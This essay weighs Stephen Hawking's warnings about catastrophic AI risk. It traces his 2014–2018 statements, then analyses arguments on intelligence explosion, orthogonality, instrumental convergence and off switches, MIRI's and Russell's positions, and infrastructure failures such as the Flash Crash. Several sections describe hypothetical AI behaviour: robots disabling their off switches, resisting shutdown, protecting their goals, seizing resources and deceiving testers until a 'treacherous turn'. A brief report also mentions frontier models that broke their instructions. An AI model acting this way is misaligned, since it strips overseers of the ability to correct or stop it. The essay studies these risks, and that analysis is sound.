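# Are Stephen Hawking's Warnings About Catastrophic AI Risk Valid, Given Today's Systems?

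## What Hawking and others warned of, and when they expected it

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge, known for his work on black holes and his popular book *A Brief History of Time*. In the last four years of his life, he repeatedly warned that artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work otherwise requiring human intelligence, could one day end the human race. He was not an AI researcher. He made the first of these warnings in 2014 with three co-authors, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. The other two, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, were physicists at MIT. Much of what Hawking said later repeats what the four wrote that year, sometimes word for word.

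Hawking warned about machines that nobody had built yet, and he also had high hopes for what AI might do for medicine and poverty. Headlines mostly left out both points.

### The statements, 2014 to 2018

The four scientists published their article, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, in 2014, when the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, about superhuman machine intelligence, was in cinemas. They wrote that dismissing such machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Their near-term concern was weapons that choose and kill their own targets, which armed forces were considering and which the UN and Human Rights Watch had advocated banning by treaty. In the medium term, they wrote, AI might bring the economy great wealth and great dislocation, a point they took from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. They discussed machines that outthink people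 only when "looking further ahead", arguing that no physical law forbids them and that such machines could go on improving their own design.

In the article, they wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". An army with autonomous weapons is a short-term problem, because someone controls the weapons and that person may be dangerous.

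They complained that the long-term problem was being neglected. They compared this to hearing that an alien civilisation would arrive in a few decades and replying only that we would leave the lights on. They named four non-profit institutes doing serious research on the problem and saw little elsewhere.

Hawking's best-known warning about AI came in December 2014, when an interviewer asked about the new system he used to communicate (he had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer). The BBC reported his answer in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." The word "full" matters because he said in the same interview that the "primitive forms" of AI developed so far had already proved very useful. He feared something able to match or surpass humans, which would redesign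 itself faster than biological evolution could follow. The headlines of the BBC report and Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014) both leave out "full", although the AP report gives the condition further down.

A month later he signed an open letter that was much milder in tone. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded and Hawking advised, drafted it. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, dates the letter to 11 January 2015 and reports over 70 initial signatories; the total later passed 11,000. The text, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), mentions "potential pitfalls" but does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". The signatories recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and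 stated an aim that few people would oppose, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

The letter was deliberately mild because Tegmark wanted common ground between researchers who saw superhuman AI as a threat to the species and researchers who thought the press had maligned their field. He succeeded. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind signed, but so did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and was among those who felt maligned. The letter is therefore good evidence that AI researchers in 2015 wanted more work on safety, but not that they shared Hawking's fear.

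The long-term worries were in a longer document that accompanied the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) later published it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Most of its short-term half covers jobs, liability for self-driving cars, privacy and software that provably meets its specification. The long-term half covers systems that surpass humans at most cognitive tasks, and how people could still correct such a system or switch it off.

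Hawking gave his most careful account of the risk in October 2015, when he answered questions from Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the exchange. A teacher of AI complained that the media had portrayed Hawking as believing in "evil AI", and asked how he would present his view to a class. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented him. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. He argued that a superintelligent system will be very good at reaching its goals, and that people are in trouble if those goals differ from theirs. He compared it to a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but will still flood an anthill in the project's area.

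Another questioner, a recent graduate in the field, asked whether Hawking was warning about current developments such as machine learning or telling people to prepare early for the distant future. "The latter," Hawking replied. This is his plainest statement of what the warning was about. The fact that Siri or a 2026 chatbot cannot wipe anyone out therefore does not refute him. Today's systems can be evidence only about whether the machines he feared are coming and how they would probably behave.

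Hawking spoke again on 19 October 2016, at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre shared by four universities. According to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he predicted that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing" in human history, and added, "We do not yet know which." He listed autonomous weapons, economic disruption and "new ways for the few to oppress the many" among the dangers. He also said that AI could develop "a will of its own", in conflict with ours. This seems to conflict with his Reddit answers a year earlier, when he told the teacher that AI could be dangerous without ill will and agreed with a biologist that people should not assume AI would have the goals of evolved creatures. The statements are consistent if "will" only means a goal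 that people did not intend, but a casual listener would have thought he meant the hostile AI shown in films.

Hawking's last word on the subject appeared after his death, in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) gives the book's publication date as 16 October 2018. Its chapter on AI, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, mostly reuses earlier material. The alien message, the anthill, the "primitive forms" and the best-or-worst line all return in nearly the same words, so the book is weak evidence that he had rethought the subject. The chapter does give more room to weapons than the 2014 article had. He asked what the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading sent the stock market tumbling, would look like among weapons systems, and he wanted the arms race stopped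 at once. He also acknowledged that researchers had begun to take seriously the risks he had said were neglected.

In 2014 the BBC balanced Hawking's warning with the view of Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" and that it would help to solve many of the world's problems. The chapter in Hawking's book repeats this almost verbatim as what "others believe". Hawking replies that, although he is well known as an optimist about the human race, he is "not so sure", a much milder statement than the one that made the headlines.

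### The AI he had in view

The AI of 2014 was narrow. The article in The Independent mentions self-driving cars, the computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* (IBM's Watson, in 2011) and three digital assistants that handled short spoken requests, Apple's Siri, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana. It calls these "merely symptoms" of an arms race in information technology. The open letter lists successes in "component tasks", including speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and walking robots. A system that could do one of these tasks could usually do none of the others. By 2016 Hawking had added a computer's victory at the board game Go to his examples.

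The AI Hawking knew best was the program that predicted his next word as he typed. It was part of his new communication system, which Intel had built with help from machine-learning specialists at the British company SwiftKey. The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* explained that the program modelled the words he had used before, much as predictive text does on a phone. It only saved him typing. The language models behind today's chatbots also begin by learning to predict the next word, but from vastly more text. Hawking therefore gave his most famous warning through a small, distantly related system, though there is no sign that he saw it that way.

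### When he expected it

Hawking's dates were loose, and they shifted. In 2014 he and his co-authors wrote of "the coming decades". He gave the BBC no date, though Carpenter, the optimist in that report, expected full AI within the next few decades. Hawking was more definite in May 2015, when he told a London conference that computers "will overtake humans" within the next 100 years, according to Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015). Five months later he told Reddit users that researchers had no consensus on timing, and advised them to distrust anyone who claimed to know for sure whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetime.

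In the book, Hawking repeated the hundred-year estimate but hedged it: computers are "likely" to overtake humans in that time if they continue to obey Moore's Law, which he stated as a doubling of speed and memory every eighteen months. The argument is thin because he didn't explain how faster chips would lead to greater intelligence.

Together, the statements put superhuman machines between a few decades and a century away. Hawking's 2015 forecast runs to about 2115, and only eleven years have passed, so it can't be called wrong yet. It is also too broad to earn him much credit for precision. He was more specific about what would set off the dangerous phase, which was AI becoming better than humans at designing AI. People can already look for signs of that.

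### From the open letter to the Statement on AI Risk

After Hawking's death, people who had signed the 2015 letter with him continued to warn about AI, some more bluntly. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The 2015 letter had avoided the word "extinction". Russell, Hinton, Bengio, Brynjolfsson, DeepMind's three founders and Ilya Sutskever, by then chief scientist of OpenAI, signed both. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, also signed the 2023 statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders from Meta, Facebook's parent company, where LeCun worked, had signed. Like Hawking, the organisers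 placed the danger in "advanced, future AI systems". The 2015 letter had asked for more research, but in 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. That call has drawn more than 134,000 signatures.

### The terms

A *catastrophic risk* is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of the lasting breakdown of essential systems across a society. An *existential risk* is the extreme case, a chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Hawking's warning to the BBC was about existential risk. A war fought with the autonomous weapons he worried about could be catastrophic but leave most of humanity alive.

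*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Hawking's "full" AI also includes machines that only match people. He expected full AI to lead to superintelligence through *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI designs a better one.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can also empty its own container. It will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The machine is working properly, but it was told to collect dirt when its owner wanted a clean floor. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Russell and colleagues put this problem as an engineer's question: "OK, I built the system wrong;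 can I fix it?" The vacuum cleaner is misaligned, but anyone can unplug it, whereas what Hawking feared would require both misalignment and loss of control.

*Present-day systems* are the AI models and agents being used or tested in 2026. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An *AI agent* is a model connected to tools that let it carry out many steps on a computer without a human approving each one. Researchers often measure agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length here means how long the task would take a skilled human.

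*Critical infrastructure* means the systems a society cannot do without, such as power, water, transport, finance, health care and communications. *Operational technology* means the computers and controllers that run the physical equipment in those systems, such as pumps, valves and generators. Hawking said almost nothing about either, and his mention of the Flash Crash is about as close as he came. Russell and colleagues came closer. They expected AI in critical roles to make up a growing share of attackers' potential targets, and thought attackers would probably use AI themselves.

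### Possible, likely, urgent

People who ask whether Hawking's concern is valid may be asking whether such a catastrophe is possible, how likely it is, or whether anyone needs to act on it now. These questions can have different answers, and much of the disagreement over his warnings comes from treating them as one.

Hawking argued from physics that machines could outthink people. He saw no deep difference between what a brain can achieve and what a computer can, so he concluded that computers can "in theory" equal human intelligence and exceed it. Even if he was right, a catastrophe would also depend on what the machines pursued and whether people could stop them. Showing that something is possible also doesn't show that it is likely. An asteroid strike is possible too, and the World Economic Forum reported that Hawking ranked it as the number one threat to Earth in the same 2018 book.

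Hawking gave no probability in any of these statements. "Either the best or the worst thing" describes the stakes and omits, without explanation, every outcome in between. Russell and colleagues were more open about the uncertainty. They wrote that researchers' estimates of whether human-level AI would succeed at all varied widely, and that few would confidently call the chance negligible. In support, they recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be wrong to rule something out, but it is a hand-picked case and can't show that the probability is high rather than merely not negligible.

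Whether to act now depends on the likelihood, but on other things as well. The same three authors compared safety research to home insurance, which people sensibly buy although their house will probably never burn down. Put roughly, if *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *L* the loss, *r* the share of the risk that some measure would remove and *C* its cost, then the measure is worth taking when

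*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

When *L* is the whole of humanity, even a small *p* can be enough. The insurance comparison obscures *r*, however, because an insurer pays out after a fire, but nobody could collect after human extinction. Early research is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster. Hawking thought it would because it would provide lead time. He told Reddit users that working out how to build beneficial AI might take decades, so the work should start at once "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

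By this reasoning, someone can doubt the catastrophe and still want the research. Members of a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2008–09 were sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", the runaway form of self-improvement, but recommended studying it anyway. Russell and colleagues used the same reasoning to justify "a modest investment" in research, where *C* is small. For a prohibition on superintelligence, *C* would be far larger, because it would include the loss of benefits that Hawking himself hoped for. Anyone who wants a prohibition therefore has to show that *p* is larger than "non-negligible", or give good reason to think that a ban would work where research would not.

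## The argument that the danger lies in more capable future systems

Hawking gave the reasons for his warning in scattered pieces, a sentence about physics in one place and an anthill in another. Computer scientists and philosophers had worked out a fuller version, much of it before he spoke. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. No physical law caps machine intelligence at the human level.
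2. AI may come to do the work of improving AI, which could carry it far past the human level, perhaps quickly.
3. A highly capable system can have almost any goal, including one that people would find pointless or harmful.
4. For many different goals, a system will achieve more if it gains resources and avoids shutdown.
5. Developers cannot yet reliably specify the goals they intend, or verify which goals a system has.

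The conclusion is that if developers build AI far more capable than people before they learn to specify and verify its goals, there is a serious chance that it will pursue something nobody intended and that nobody will be able to stop it. The argument does not depend on the AI being malicious or conscious, or on the capabilities of the chatbots of 2026.

### From physics to an intelligence explosion

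The physical premise, that a machine could outperform the human brain, is the safest of the five. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defended it by asking what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain, and it is hard to think of any. But a machine that physics permits might still cost too much to build, or require an idea that nobody has for two hundred years.

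The argument therefore also depends on people continuing to try, and Russell explained why they probably will. He imagined that general-purpose AI, which could quickly learn to perform well at any task people can, would raise everyone on Earth to a living standard considered respectable in a rich country. World output would grow from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, and he put the present value of the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion. The figure is rough and depends on his choice of a 5% discount rate. Even if it is a hundred times too high, the extra income would still be worth more than a year of world output.

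The idea that AI could improve itself comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated to 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

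Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most later work on the subject is about that condition.

"Unquestionably" was too strong. Whether there is an explosion depends on how much each round of improvement helps with the next. Suppose the first improvement designed by AI adds *g* points of capability on some scale, and each later one adds *k* times as much as the one before. If *k* is below 1, the total gain approaches

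*g* / (1 − *k*).

With *g* = 10 and *k* = 0.5, the process stalls at 20 points. With *k* = 0.9 it reaches 100, and with *k* at 1 or above it grows without limit. Good's reasoning shows that the loop can start, but it doesn't determine *k*. Better designs may get harder to find, and experiments take time and chips however clever the designer is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and probably the best-known pessimist about AI risk, wrote a long paper on how intelligence grows when it is reinvested this way and titled the last chapter "An Open Problem".

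A low *k* would only partly support the sceptic's case, because human researchers could still develop superhuman AI, only later. An intelligence explosion would mainly shorten the time people have to notice and react.

### Capability without good intentions

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. He called this the *orthogonality thesis*, and he was responding to the common objection that a really intelligent machine would understand that harming people is wrong. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A route-finding program serves an ambulance and a getaway car equally well, and Bostrom claims that the same holds however good the planner becomes. His examples are a superintelligence that only counts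 the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that only calculates digits of pi.

Some philosophers hold that there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them. Bostrom replied that a system could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever ability is needed to understand them. He used an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan very well for the other six days.

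Because the thesis is only about what is possible, it doesn't establish how likely the danger is. Bostrom acknowledged part of this in a footnote, writing that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence any goal one likes. It also leaves open which goals real training methods produce. Present-day language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and then from human judgements of their answers, so any goals they acquire may be much closer to ours than those of a mind picked at random from all possible minds.

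Bostrom thought in 2012 that a machine that valued only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. Developers can now easily make a model that discusses human welfare sensibly, and would have a hard time making one that pursued only the digits of pi. But a model can discuss welfare without valuing it, so Bostrom may still be right about the difficulty of building a machine that values it.

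### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that even a machine built to count sand would be dangerous, and he used a chess-playing robot as his example. Omohundro (2009), in the lecture *AGI-08 Talk*, reasoned that a robot that has been switched off plays no more chess, so any action that allows a shutdown scores very badly by the robot's own measure. A powerful enough chess robot would resist being switched off. It would also break into other computers, copy itself and take resources, because more machines would let it play more and better chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, while adults in his audiences stood up red-faced to object.

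Scientific American published a version of the argument that uses coffee instead of chess, and invented numbers can illustrate it. A robot's only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee. It succeeds 95% of the time if people can switch it off on the way, and 96% of the time if it disables the switch first. Because only the coffee counts, that small gain is reason enough to disable the switch, even if the robot doesn't fear death or dislike its owner.

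Bostrom generalised this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, under which many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals because these help with a wide range of final goals. Besides survival and resources, he listed better reasoning, better technology and the protection of the final goal itself. An agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goal, because after a change it would stop working towards the current one. Goal protection is the troubling one for developers, since correcting a flawed system means changing its goals.

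An AI system may use a lot of resources even if its goal is modest. Bostrom imagined a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the count again and again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the machine would keep checking as long as doing so had no downside and it had no better use for the resources.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that a system will do whatever would help it achieve its goals. Bostrom himself listed several exceptions. Acquiring resources takes effort, and rivals may already hold them. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any single copy. His argument for self-preservation also applies only to goals that extend some way into the future, so a program that answers one question and stops gains nothing by surviving. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007)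 defines its "drives" as tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted", so developers could work to counteract them.

Omohundro tried to close the gap with a theorem from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. An agent that avoids all such waste must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some *utility function*, a numerical score for outcomes. He argued that a self-improving system would remove its own inconsistencies until it behaved this way. But the theorem only requires consistent preferences, and a system could consistently prefer to stop whenever its owner presses the button. The alarming result follows only if the system's preferences also concern the state of the world over a long period and give little weight to human instructions. No theorem about rational choice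 can show whether training produces such preferences, because that depends on how the system is engineered.

### Goals that developers cannot write down or check

If developers could give a system exactly the right goal, its tendency to gather resources would be useful. The argument therefore depends largely on Russell's claim that they can't. In the usual approach to AI, which he calls the "standard model", people specify a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) explained the danger of leaving things out of that objective by describing a system that controls *n* variables when its objective mentions only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. It will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be terrible.

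An AI system that runs a factory might have the objective of maximising output, with no mention of the nearby river. If dumping another tonne of waste in the river raises output by a hundredth of a percent, the best plan includes dumping it, and the same goes for the next tonne. The river has zero weight in the calculation, so no amount of damage gives the system a reason to stop, whereas with even a small weight, enough damage would. Russell expects the problem to get worse with capability, because a strong optimiser will discover that dumping helps, while a weak one might never do so. He compares the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

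In his 2022 essay, Russell concluded that the standard model makes loss of control "almost inevitable" once capable machines work outside the laboratory. The essay does not fully fit the AI of 2026. Developers train a language model on text, examples and ratings instead of writing out everything people care about, and it picks up a great deal that nobody spelled out. This makes it easier to specify what people want than Russell's factory-style cases suggest, but harder to verify what the model has learned, because that is spread over billions of numbers that engineers cannot read as they would read a program.

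Testing does not fully solve this, as Bostrom explained at the end of his paper. An agent that cares only about calculating digits of pi may find it useful to cooperate with people while it depends on them. If it later expects to calculate more digits without them, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Good conduct before that point would not distinguish it from a system with the intended goals.

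The premise is weakest on how large the mismatch in aims would be. Catastrophe requires a mismatch that is both large and impossible to correct, and firms survive the small differences between every employee's aims and the employer's. Proponents reply that strong optimisation turns small omissions into large harms, and that a system with a reason to protect its goals would resist correction. Both replies depend on other parts of the argument, so confidence in the whole should be lower than in any part. Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all five hold at 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The premises are not fully independent, and the one about physics deserves more than 80%, so the figure means little. The calculation is still a good reason to distrust anyone who presents the conclusion as proved, though even a 33% chance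 that it is true would be frightening.

### Harmless systems as evidence

People who hold this view are unimpressed when someone points out that today's AI has not tried to take over the world. Their reasoning is sound as far as it goes. An observation counts against a theory only if it was less likely on that theory than on its rivals. In symbols, what matters is the ratio

P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*),

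where *H* is the hypothesis that superhuman AI would be dangerous and *E* is the fact that chatbots have not seized power. Both sides expected *E*, since a chatbot could not seize power whatever its goals. The ratio is close to 1 and nobody should change their mind much. Russell takes this line himself. According to Freethink's *How to stop runaway AI*, he doubts that current generative tools, the kind that produce text and images on request, are necessarily a significant threat, and worries about what comes after them.

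The claim is thus that AI has not crossed a certain threshold but is moving towards it. Russell rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which machines will one day pass us, because a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and a chess program is the reverse. A claim about a threshold should therefore specify which abilities would make an uncorrected goal dangerous. Plausible candidates are planning over weeks or months, spreading to other computers, deceiving the people who run the tests, and doing AI research unaided. People can measure whether AI is getting closer to these abilities, and a later section presents such measurements.

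A serious weakness of this defence is that believers can count an AI system's misbehaviour as confirmation, but explain away good behaviour by saying the system is too weak to misbehave or is pretending. They could give the same reply in 2126 as in 2026. Omohundro's lecture shows how easily this problem arises, because he made his prediction about any "sufficiently powerful" system. Chess programs now beat every human, and none of them resists being switched off. His defenders can fairly answer that these programs contain no representation of an off switch or of the computer they run on. But then superhuman skill at chess does not make a system "sufficiently powerful", and his defenders should explain what would.

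The best reply is to say in advance which observations would lower one's confidence. At least four would be relevant:

- AI capabilities level off for several years while spending on chips and research keeps rising. Superhuman AI would remain possible but look much further away.
- AI does most of the work of AI research and progress fails to speed up. That would point to a low *k* and make an explosion unlikely.
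- As agents become more capable, they take real-seeming chances to avoid shutdown or gain unauthorised access less and less often, including when they have no sign that anyone is testing them.
- One team of researchers plants a hidden goal in a model, and a second team that does not know the goal finds it reliably by examining the model's insides. The method keeps working on larger models.

None of these is conclusive. A sufficiently clever deceiver would also pass the shutdown tests, so the last item is especially important because it is the only one that doesn't rely on the system's behaviour. The objection succeeds against someone whom none of the four would sway, since that person is no longer making a claim about the world, but it fails against anyone who would revise their view in response to them. Such a person also has to accept bad results as evidence. By late 2026, TVW, a public-affairs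 broadcaster in Washington State, had noted reports of frontier models that violated their instructions in tests and in some cases broke into real companies.

### When waiting for a warning is reasonable

Suppose that the danger is real but that clear warning signs will come before it. Whether it is sensible to wait for them depends on *D*, the number of years it takes to develop adequate safeguards, and *W*, the number of years between a clear warning and the first system dangerous enough to need those safeguards. If work begins only at the warning, the world will lack adequate safeguards for *D* − *W* years after that system arrives, or for no time if *W* is at least as large as *D*.

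If safeguards take ten years and the warning comes three years ahead, the gap is seven years. Other numbers give very different answers:

| Years to develop safeguards (*D*) | Years of clear warning (*W*) | Gap if work starts at the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 years |
| 20 | 3 | 17 years |
| 10 | 8 | 2 years |
| 10 | 12 | none |
| 2 | 3 | none |

Waiting is reasonable in the last two rows. Someone who expects slow, visible progress, or who thinks engineers will build safeguards quickly once they can see the system they need to protect against, can accept the whole argument above and still see no need to hurry. Much of the disagreement about urgency is about *D* and *W*, which people seldom state.

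The distance to the danger matters less than one might think, because nobody knows when it will arrive. If the first dangerous system were known to be 40 years away, a ten-year programme to prepare for it could wait 30 years. But if people waited for a warning that came in year 37, they would start seven years late. Hawking's 2014 article imagines aliens who announce when they will arrive, but no such date is known for AI. Russell quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and that success would take between five and 500 years. *I. J. Good*, an entry in an online record of failed AI predictions, quotes Good's narrower and mistaken forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

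A reasonable objection to starting now is that early work may be wasted, because nobody yet knows what the dangerous systems will look like. If a year of research before the warning is worth only half a year of research after it, closing a seven-year gap takes 14 years of early work. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to write out their goals as explicit utility functions, and a safeguard designed around that expectation would be of little use on a language model, which has no such function to inspect. Some early work has kept its value, though, because the question of how to build a system that accepts correction is the same for both kinds of machine.

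People can also make *W* longer. If governments could halt development at the first clear warning, a seven-year pause would close a seven-year gap without any early research. A plan to wait and then stop is coherent, but it depends on everyone stopping when the systems are most valuable.

### Extinction by default, or a risk people can avoid

People who accept the argument disagree about the outcome. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, take the bleakest view. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. They say that training rewards systems for pursuing goals effectively but gives developers no way to choose which goals a superintelligence ends up with, and that those goals are extremely unlikely to match human values by luck. In their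 view, a superintelligence would take the resources people live on, even without hating people, and would defeat any resistance, much as the chess program Stockfish beats any human opponent although nobody can predict its exact moves. They want a worldwide halt to large-scale work on general AI, with a possible exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

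The chess comparison rightly shows that people can predict who will win without predicting how. But it is misleading about starting positions, because Stockfish begins with the same pieces as its opponent, whereas a new AI system begins with no army, no factories and no legal right to its own computers. Part of the dispute is how far intelligence alone can make up for that.

Even MIRI's position is conditional. Aaron Scher, who works there, told TVW that superintelligence would go catastrophically wrong if humanity built it "with our current methods and our current understanding". Russell would probably agree, since he has called loss of control almost inevitable under the standard model. He disagrees with MIRI about the remedy because he thinks he can see what a better method looks like.

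Russell's proposal is to build machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Picture a household robot that is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It calculates an 80% chance that the owner will be pleased, worth 10 points, and a 20% chance that the papers are precious, worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it announces the plan and lets the owner switch it off, the owner will do so only in the bad case, and the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot does better with a working switch. In general, if *U* is the uncertain value of an action to the owner,

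E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring to an owner who always judges correctly, and the right side is the best value the robot can get by acting alone. The coffee robot had no reason to defer because it was certain of its goal.

The result is elegant but limited. The advantage disappears when the robot becomes sure that it knows what the owner wants, and it shrinks when the owner makes mistakes, as Russell acknowledges owners do. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that someone who lost at chess had wanted to lose. People also disagree with each other and change their preferences over time, and a machine might learn to change those preferences itself. It is also unclear how to train a large language model to be uncertain about what people want rather than just sound modest.

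Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed the neural networks behind today's AI, also think the risk is serious and avoidable. Both signed the 2023 statement that called for making its reduction a global priority, which implies that it can be reduced. Their remedies differ from Russell's. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals in the world. Without such goals, an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown. Hinton suggested the same year that developers try to give AI something like a maternal instinct, since a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. His idea is closer to a hope than to a research programme like Bengio's, and neither man has yet shown that his approach works on a system more capable than people.

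So the two camps share most of the premises but disagree about whether people can find a remedy in time and whether they will get more than one attempt. Ordinary engineering may be enough if early failures are small and people can repair them. But if the first serious failure leaves no chance to try again, a remedy has to work the first time it is used on the systems that matter, and the case for a halt becomes much stronger.

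A technical remedy would not resolve all of Russell's concerns either. He fears that some "Dr. Evil" will remove the safety features and deploy a badly designed system anyway, and he is discouraged by the world's record against malicious software. He also describes how, even without a villain or a disobedient machine, people could gradually hand the management of their civilisation to AI because it is convenient, until they no longer know how to run it themselves.

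## The argument that the danger lies in what AI is put in charge of

A second argument for concern is that the harm an AI system can do depends on its intelligence, but also on how much authority people give it and how badly they need whatever it controls. Russell pictures people handing over the running of their civilisation until they have forgotten how to do it, which could happen even with a fairly stupid machine if too much depended on it.

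A rough measure of harm is the number of errors, times the number of people each one affects, times the hours until someone fixes it. Suppose a water company's chatbot misinforms 1,000 customers a year and wastes an hour of each one's time, for a total of 1,000 person-hours of harm. A pump controller that fails once a year and leaves 200,000 people without water for 12 hours causes 2.4 million, even though it is far more reliable and may be far simpler. Better AI lowers the number of errors, but the number of people affected depends on what the system controls, and the hours depend on whether staff notice the fault and can take over.

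Engineers have let simple automatic devices control dangerous equipment for more than a century, mostly with good results, because they can work out in advance how a relay or a float valve will fail. Nobody can do this for a large neural network. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the performance of leading systems "jagged". Systems that could answer expert-level science questions still had trouble recovering from basic errors in long tasks, so we can't assume that a model that does hard tasks well will also do easy ones well.

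### How a limited system can do great damage

An automatic system can do its damage before anyone understands what is happening. The usual example is the Flash Crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, which involved ordinary automated trading rather than AI. An American fund company set a program to sell $4.1 billion worth of stock-index futures, contracts that track the share market. According to the US market regulators, the program sold at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and resold them, largely to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Other firms' programs stopped buying. The Dow Jones share index was soon down about 9% on the day, mostly because of a fall that took minutes, and it recovered most of the loss that afternoon. Nobody disputes the speed of the crash, but the regulators'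 account of its causes may be incomplete, because US prosecutors later also blamed a London trader's fake orders.

The same thing could happen in a control room. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partners in six other countries, urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

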